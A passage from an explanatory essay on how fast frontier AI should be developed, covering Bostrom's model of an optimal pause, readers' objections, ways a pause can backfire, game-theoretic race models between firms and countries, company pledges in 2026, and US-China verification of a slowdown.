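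A late pause also means keeping a very capable system, which may be dangerous even before its release, as the Hugging Face intrusion showed. Bostrom acknowledges that deployment may be gradual, with no single launch, but he expects his main points to carry over. He also considers a world in which near-AGI systems double everyone's death rate, for instance by spreading biological weapons. If AGI is available now and the initial risk is 20%, the best pause in that world shrinks from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

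Gan's model, discussed earlier, favours a pause at the beginning, when the system is less dangerous to operate. An early pause is less risky and its benefits last longer if the most useful lessons come from weaker systems, but Bostrom's late pause is more valuable if those lessons can come only from the final system. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth, so the choice depends on judgement.

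Finally, somebody must be able to start the pause and end it at the right time. Bostrom thinks the length of the pause may be easier to influence than when AGI arrives, which depends heavily on technical difficulty and competitive investment. Yet he puts the current leader's advantage at a few months, and many of the pauses he considers best last more than a year. A company that hurried to AGI and then found it couldn't pause would launch at the 50% risk in the earlier table.

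### Readers' objections

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* surprised many readers because his earlier work had stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. In the forum discussion, one reader objected that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, since they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another argued that earlier generations, following the paper's reasoning, would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct.

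Bostrom replied that he considers this perspective only one part of a more complicated ethical view, worth studying separately before combining it with others. He agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, but added that concern for ageing parents favours an earlier one. He also pointed out that governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now.

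Caring even a little about future generations can change Bostrom's results considerably. One reader tested this by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future people. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's simplest timing formula gives a wait of about 9 years and a launch at 32% risk. Giving up a tenth of the resulting life expectancy allows a wait of about 22 years, which halves the risk to 16%. So a mostly self-interested person could still reject the earlier date.

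Another reader questioned a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of catastrophe mean the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people, with long lives for the rest. Most people would find the certain deaths appalling, and the gamble is worse for anyone who cares about humanity's survival, since it may leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom answered that his simplest calculation shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He added that killing people to carry out a lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

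Several readers wanted Bostrom to discuss other ways of extending life more, such as better medicine or preserving brains for later revival. He agreed that progress on ageing would justify a longer wait. In his model, with AGI available now and an initial risk of 80%, the best pause would grow from 6.3 years to 18 if the death rate before launch fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old. He was doubtful about brain preservation because so few people choose it. He also suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed up medical research, which would be another reason to save any pause for a late stage.

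In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom says he thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and notes that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He also suspects that Bostrom's caveats will let him disown reckless conclusions that policymakers may draw from the paper. Bostrom's paper states that it supports no particular policy, but its conclusion offers the harbour slogan as a possible practical lesson. Readers who remember only the slogan will miss how much the argument depends on leaving out future generations.

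### How a pause can go wrong

Despite this criticism, Bostrom thinks a well-run pause near the end could be valuable. But he has doubts about trying to bring one about, and he lists more than a dozen ways the attempt could backfire.

If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to support one later. Warnings that governments ignore can have the same effect if no catastrophe follows. A brief pause could also become permanent, because at each planned restart the people in charge may prefer to wait a little longer.

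A pause might also make AI development more dangerous by moving it into secret projects or less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security could shift research to the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on weapons. Strict enforcement might prevent this, but it would require powerful authorities that could become oppressive. Bostrom also lists compute overhang among the risks of a pause.

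These dangers depend on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to use some of its lead for extra precautions, since this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, but it is more likely to produce useless rules or outlive its purpose. An international ban could prevent the work from moving abroad, but restarting it would be harder. As a more limited option, he suggests that the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

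The list doesn't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Bostrom gives no probabilities for the failures, and some make others less likely. For example, a pause that everybody evades is unlikely to become permanent. He also mentions that an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could still increase funding for safety research.

### Pacing the frontier

Two appeals in 2026 called for the most advanced AI developers to slow down. Employees of AI companies issued a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September. Amodei wanted "an extra year or two". Unlike employees, a chief executive can commit a company to a slower pace as well as press for one.

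Amodei proposed three steps, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate the pace of progress, and countries would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

The essay was a change of emphasis for Amodei. Earlier in the year, Haggstrom had criticised him over *The Adolescence of Technology*. In that essay, which ended with the words "We have no time to lose", Amodei described many dangers of AI but insisted on pushing its capabilities forward.

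Under Bostrom's assumed rates, a two-year delay once AGI is available would cut the risk by about half. The same delay beforehand, with research reducing risk by 5% a year, would cut it by only about 10%. An earlier slowdown could still give institutions time they need. Judging by past experience, two years might be enough for one fairly narrow law such as New York's, but it would be very little time for a new treaty.

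Evaluators inside companies wouldn't slow development by themselves. They would be useful in a similar way to the tests in Bostrom's model, but how useful would depend on what companies let them see and publish. When METR studied Anthropic, for example, the company removed key evidence before publication.

Opponents of the proposal have different reasons. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed to his own company's decision to delay a model (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). That decision shows that a company can delay a release without an agreement, but not that its rivals will do the same. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want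 an indefinite global ban, would presumably consider a year or two far too short.

By early December, outside scrutiny had advanced further than coordination on speed. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised external audits. OpenAI paused training in response to its own incidents, so its pauses are weak evidence that rivals will agree to slow down together. In Bostrom's model, tests are useful because a bad result delays the launch. But the accord is voluntary, so a company could still launch after its auditor finds a serious danger.

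## Does competition use up the time gained?

The arguments for and against speed both assume that people spend extra time on safeguards, but in a race, a developer that slows down may just give its rivals time to catch up. Unless its rivals slow down too, it can delay safely only for as long as its lead, the number of months it is ahead of its nearest rival. An auditor's warning therefore helps only if the developer can stop without falling behind.

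### A four-month lead and a twelve-month response

Suppose a company reaches a dangerous capability in month 0, its nearest rival is four months behind, and a working safeguard takes 12 months to build. The company stops development and keeps the system locked away. If the rival carries on at its usual pace, it reaches the same capability in month 4, 8 months before the safeguard is ready, so the company's pause has covered only a third of the time needed to build it.

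Covering all of it would require the rival to slow to a third of its pace. Otherwise, someone has to start work on the safeguard 8 months before the capability arrives, or find a way to build the safeguard in 4 months.

The rival may need more than four months to catch up, because part of its progress comes from copying the leader. When the leader stops, the rival gradually runs out of things to copy. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, if the rival was keeping pace with the leader until then and its own research continues at a steady speed,

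catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u,

where u is the ratio of copied progress to the rival's own research at the moment the leader stops. The table applies this to a four-month lead.

| Share of the rival's progress that comes from copying | Catch-up time | Time without the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 80% | 8 months | 4 months |
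| 94% | 12 months | None |

Gan reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the leading country's lead at four to eight months and thinks the follower would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. With a four-month lead, catching up would take a year only if the follower got almost all of its progress by copying. With an eight-month lead, the share of progress that comes from copying would be 58%. Nobody has measured this share, so a company that counts on a year of safe delay is taking a considerable risk.

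Faster progress can also shorten the lead. If the rival trails by a fixed amount of capability and everyone moves twice as fast, a four-month lead shrinks to two months. The safeguard still takes 12 months, so with no copying the pause covers only a sixth of the response time.

### How long the leads are

Since 2023, American companies have developed every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles the index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

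Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, are closer to the frontier, trailing it by about four months in Epoch's estimate for 2026. Even if every company at the frontier stopped on reaching a dangerous capability, an open-weight model with the same capability might appear well before a 12-month response was complete, and nobody could recall it. However, the estimate is an average over many tests, so it is only a rough guide to a particular danger. The lag in hacking or biology may be longer or shorter.

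The gaps between leading companies look smaller still. On the Arena leaderboard, people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, four of these companies were within 25 points of each other, according to Stanford HAI's yearly report on AI (2026). Anthropic had 1,503 points and OpenAI had 1,481. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. The Chinese company DeepSeek, with 1,424 points, would still win about 39% of votes against Anthropic.

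People's votes on everyday answers don't measure dangerous capabilities, and companies may have stronger systems they haven't released. But the scores suggest that an American company's nearest American rival will catch up with it much sooner than China will catch up with the United States.

### Trading safety for speed

Competition can also lead developers to cut precautions even if the arrival date stays the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

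Teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which is their enmity, e, in the model. If e is 0, a team is as happy with a rival's success as with its own, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its level of safety is

s = Δ / e,

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. Suppose the lead is 0.2 and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3, and it would prefer a 30% chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.2, where the second team could win only by causing certain disaster. The chance of disaster is then 80%. If e were 0.5, the leader could afford a safety level of 0.4, which would cut the chance of disaster to 60%.

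More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the leader is then likely to have a closer rival. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e is 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. These figures would fall to 50% and 80% if the teams did not know anyone's capability, including their own.

Armstrong and colleagues measure the lead in capability rather than time, and their teams choose only once, so the model can't show how long a developer should delay. In the model, safety can only hurt a team's chances in the race, but in practice customers may pay more for a reliable system.

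### More firms and more resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, but leaves less to spend on reducing the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. A catastrophe would harm every firm, including those that lost the race.

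If more firms share the same total resources, they spend a larger fraction on speed, and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic when it arrives. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI's expected arrival forward, but the effect on risk depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms expect to gain from AGI, and extra resources make it safer. Above that number, firms race even though they expect to lose, and extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

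A much simpler model with invented numbers shows how the effect can change direction. In it, the chance of catastrophe equals the share of resources that the winning firm spent on speed. The winner gains 1 if its AGI is safe, and every firm loses 1 if it isn't. A firm's chance of reaching AGI in any year is proportional to its spending on speed, and firms care less about gains and losses that come later.

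| Number of firms | Chance of catastrophe, very scarce resources | Chance of catastrophe, very plentiful resources | Each firm's expected gain, plentiful resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 25% | 29% | −0.14 |

With two firms, each expects to gain. When resources are scarce, AGI is a long way off, and the firms favour speed because they are impatient for the prize. When resources are plentiful, AGI will arrive soon anyway, so the firms can spend a larger share on safety. With five firms, each expects to lose, so impatience makes them want to delay AGI. When resources are scarce, they hold back because they can postpone the loss for a long time. When resources are plentiful, holding back brings much less benefit, so they compete for the prize instead.

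A firm still has no reason to leave the five-firm race. If it left, the other four would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 27%, and it would give up its chance of winning, so its expected loss would rise from 0.14 to 0.27. Dziuda gives the same explanation for the firms' behaviour in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). Her co-author Ethan Bueno de Mesquita adds that executives may sincerely want regulation while they invest billions, because a rule that applies to every firm reduces the pressure to sacrifice safety.

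*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also describes conditions in which firms deploy AGI as fast as possible despite an expected loss. It proposes making developers legally liable for harm. Damages would be useless after human extinction, but the same faults can cause smaller disasters, and a developer that fears paying for those may take more care in general. This works only if smaller disasters are likely enough and courts can make the developer pay.

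### Policies that might slow a race

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies can help, though only in some environments. For example, reducing the number of firms lowers the share of resources that goes to speed. In their simplified model, going from five firms to two lowers the chance of catastrophe from 29% to 20% when resources are plentiful. But mergers would also leave fewer people in charge of very powerful systems, and Forethought worries that a small group could seize extreme power.

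Limits on computing power are a good idea only in a crowded market. With two firms in the simplified model, scarcer resources raise the risk from 20% towards 25%. Dziuda therefore suggests first limiting the number of competitors, then giving the rest enough support to pursue both safety and capability. A government project that puts safety first could also help by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to be more careful.

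The other option is for one firm to commit credibly to moving slowly and spending more on safety. According to the Harris School of Public Policy article, its competitors should slow down in response. If they slow down only a little, most of the danger remains.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies this in a scenario with three companies. If they race, the takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, as in his pause scenario. If a common rule holds all three to the pace that is best for them jointly, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%. If only one company adopts that pace, the others reduce capability research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction achieved by the common rule.

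These results depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements and on how much a company gains by arriving first. In some versions of the model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by speeding up. The common rule is also much less effective if foreign competition limits how long the companies can delay. With a limit of 12 months, the best common rule leaves the chance of catastrophe at 47%.

### Seeing that a rival has stopped

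In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh quote the exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask what makes such an agreement difficult.

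In the model, two firms can each stop development for good. A firm still earns money from its existing technology after it stops, but its rival can erode those earnings by continuing. Development carries a growing risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits, and the risk disappears only when both have stopped. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other does, but neither wants to stop alone.

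If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race always has a limit, because at some point a firm knows that if it stops, its rival will too. If firms are slow to find out, the one that stops first could lose ground for a long time before its rival responds, so both may race until disaster. Faster monitoring brings the race to an end, though each firm may still wait a while, hoping the other will stop first.

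Lack of trust can undo this. If each firm thinks its rival is fairly likely to never stop, whatever happens, both keep racing until the disaster. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster monitoring then has mixed effects, because it reduces what a firm loses by stopping first, but also what it loses by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped.

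Information about a rival helps or harms depending on what it reveals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that sees a close rival takes more risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival stop can stop as well. An agreement might therefore work best if inspectors confirmed that training had stopped without revealing how capable each company's systems are.

### Would an earlier arrival mean fewer competitors?

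OpenAI argued for an early start partly because it hoped developers would find it easier to coordinate early on. The race models partly support this, since fewer competitors generally mean less danger, and a small group can reach an agreement more easily. If AI arrived decades later, cheaper chips and widely known methods might let many more companies and countries build it.

The counterargument is that early success attracts competitors. In the simplified model, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if two firms start early with plentiful resources. If their success attracts three more firms, the chance rises to 29%, which is higher than the 25% chance in a later race between three firms. The early start reduces the danger only if the first two firms reach an agreement before the newcomers arrive.

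Recent events fit the counterargument better. By March 2026, Stanford listed six companies in the top tier, two of them Chinese. Financial commitments have also grown. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone made deals for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of the commitments stretch years ahead. Investors who have paid for rapid growth will probably resist a slowdown, which makes an agreement to slow down harder to reach than it would have been before the money was committed.

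States also have reasons to join the race. In a paper on how AI competition might look in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China's Communist Party to catch up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Governments therefore bring money to the race, along with what the 2013 model calls high enmity.

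Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the common view that each side does best by racing whatever the other does, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, moving fast helps a country less than it first appears, because the country loses part of its lead when its rival responds. Even a country that cares only about its own interests might then do better to show restraint.

For several years, few companies could build the most advanced systems, yet they reached no agreement on how fast to proceed. This suggests that starting early doesn't automatically lead to coordination, though none of the evidence here proves that a later arrival would have brought fewer competitors.

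### What companies have promised

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

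The change makes the lead an explicit limit on delay. This is understandable, since a pause by one company may achieve little if others continue. But if every leading company adopted the same condition while they were this close together, none would have to pause, however dangerous their systems became. A promise to pause if the others did would avoid this problem, as long as each company could check what the others were doing.

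Companies can still choose to stop some of their work. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Like OpenAI's two-week training pause, these interruptions were responses to problems the company had already found. They were also short enough to fit within a lead of a few months, so they are weaker evidence that a company would stop for a year.

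OpenAI's promise in September to match Anthropic's commitment on independent evaluators was a useful step because both rivals accepted the same burden. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, responded to Dario Amodei's essay on pacing by posting "Dario is right", but the post doesn't commit xAI to anything.

Neither these promises nor the White House accord restricts speed, and Gan concludes that the accord wouldn't slow the race in his model. More safety work could even encourage faster development. In the model, if all three companies raised the share of computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, they would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, but only from 75% to 54%. If a common rule also controlled their speed, the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

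By early December, the companies still had no common limit on speed, and such a limit might face legal difficulties. Gan notes that even the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set safety standards may raise concerns under competition law, which generally discourages agreements between rivals.

### The United States and China

Even if all American companies slowed down together, they could safely do so only until a foreign rival caught up. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses the AI Futures Project's scenario to compare a pause by one country with a pause by two. In this comparison, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both do.

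An agreement adds little to a pause that fits within the leader's catch-up time. Its main advantage is allowing a longer pause. After a 24-month pause, the chance of catastrophe is 7% if the danger ends everywhere once the first country completes the takeoff safely. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until it completes its own takeoff, the chance is 79%. In that case, the agreement would also need to make the follower's development safer.

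Each country would be tempted to cheat. In the paper's invented payoffs, an agreement that both sides keep is worth 2.5 to each, an open race is worth 1, and a secret advance that the other side doesn't answer in time is worth 3.2. If the other side discovers the advance in time, it restarts its own programme and the open race resumes. A country gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of timely discovery is p and

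3.2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 2.5,

which gives p of about 32%. That may sound easy to achieve, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

A pause also becomes harder to maintain as it continues. Both countries' computing power keeps growing, so a follower that breaks the agreement can catch up more quickly. In the example, it would need 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two years. Inspectors then have to discover cheating sooner, which costs more. After about 19 months, monitoring becomes too expensive for the agreement to hold. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months. These dates are illustrative, but a pause of several years would probably need controls on new chips or steadily better inspection.

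The actual talks are at a much earlier stage. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments planned to hold the next exchange by November. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

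An incident channel could shorten response times by helping one country learn sooner of a danger the other has discovered, but it wouldn't let either country verify that the other had stopped a training run. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that almost any lasting restraint requires such verification, because a country that slows down alone risks falling behind. The 1987 agreement that let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites is a precedent. Governments could start building systems to monitor AI chips before they agree on whether to slow, steer or stop development, because all three would require largely the same systems.
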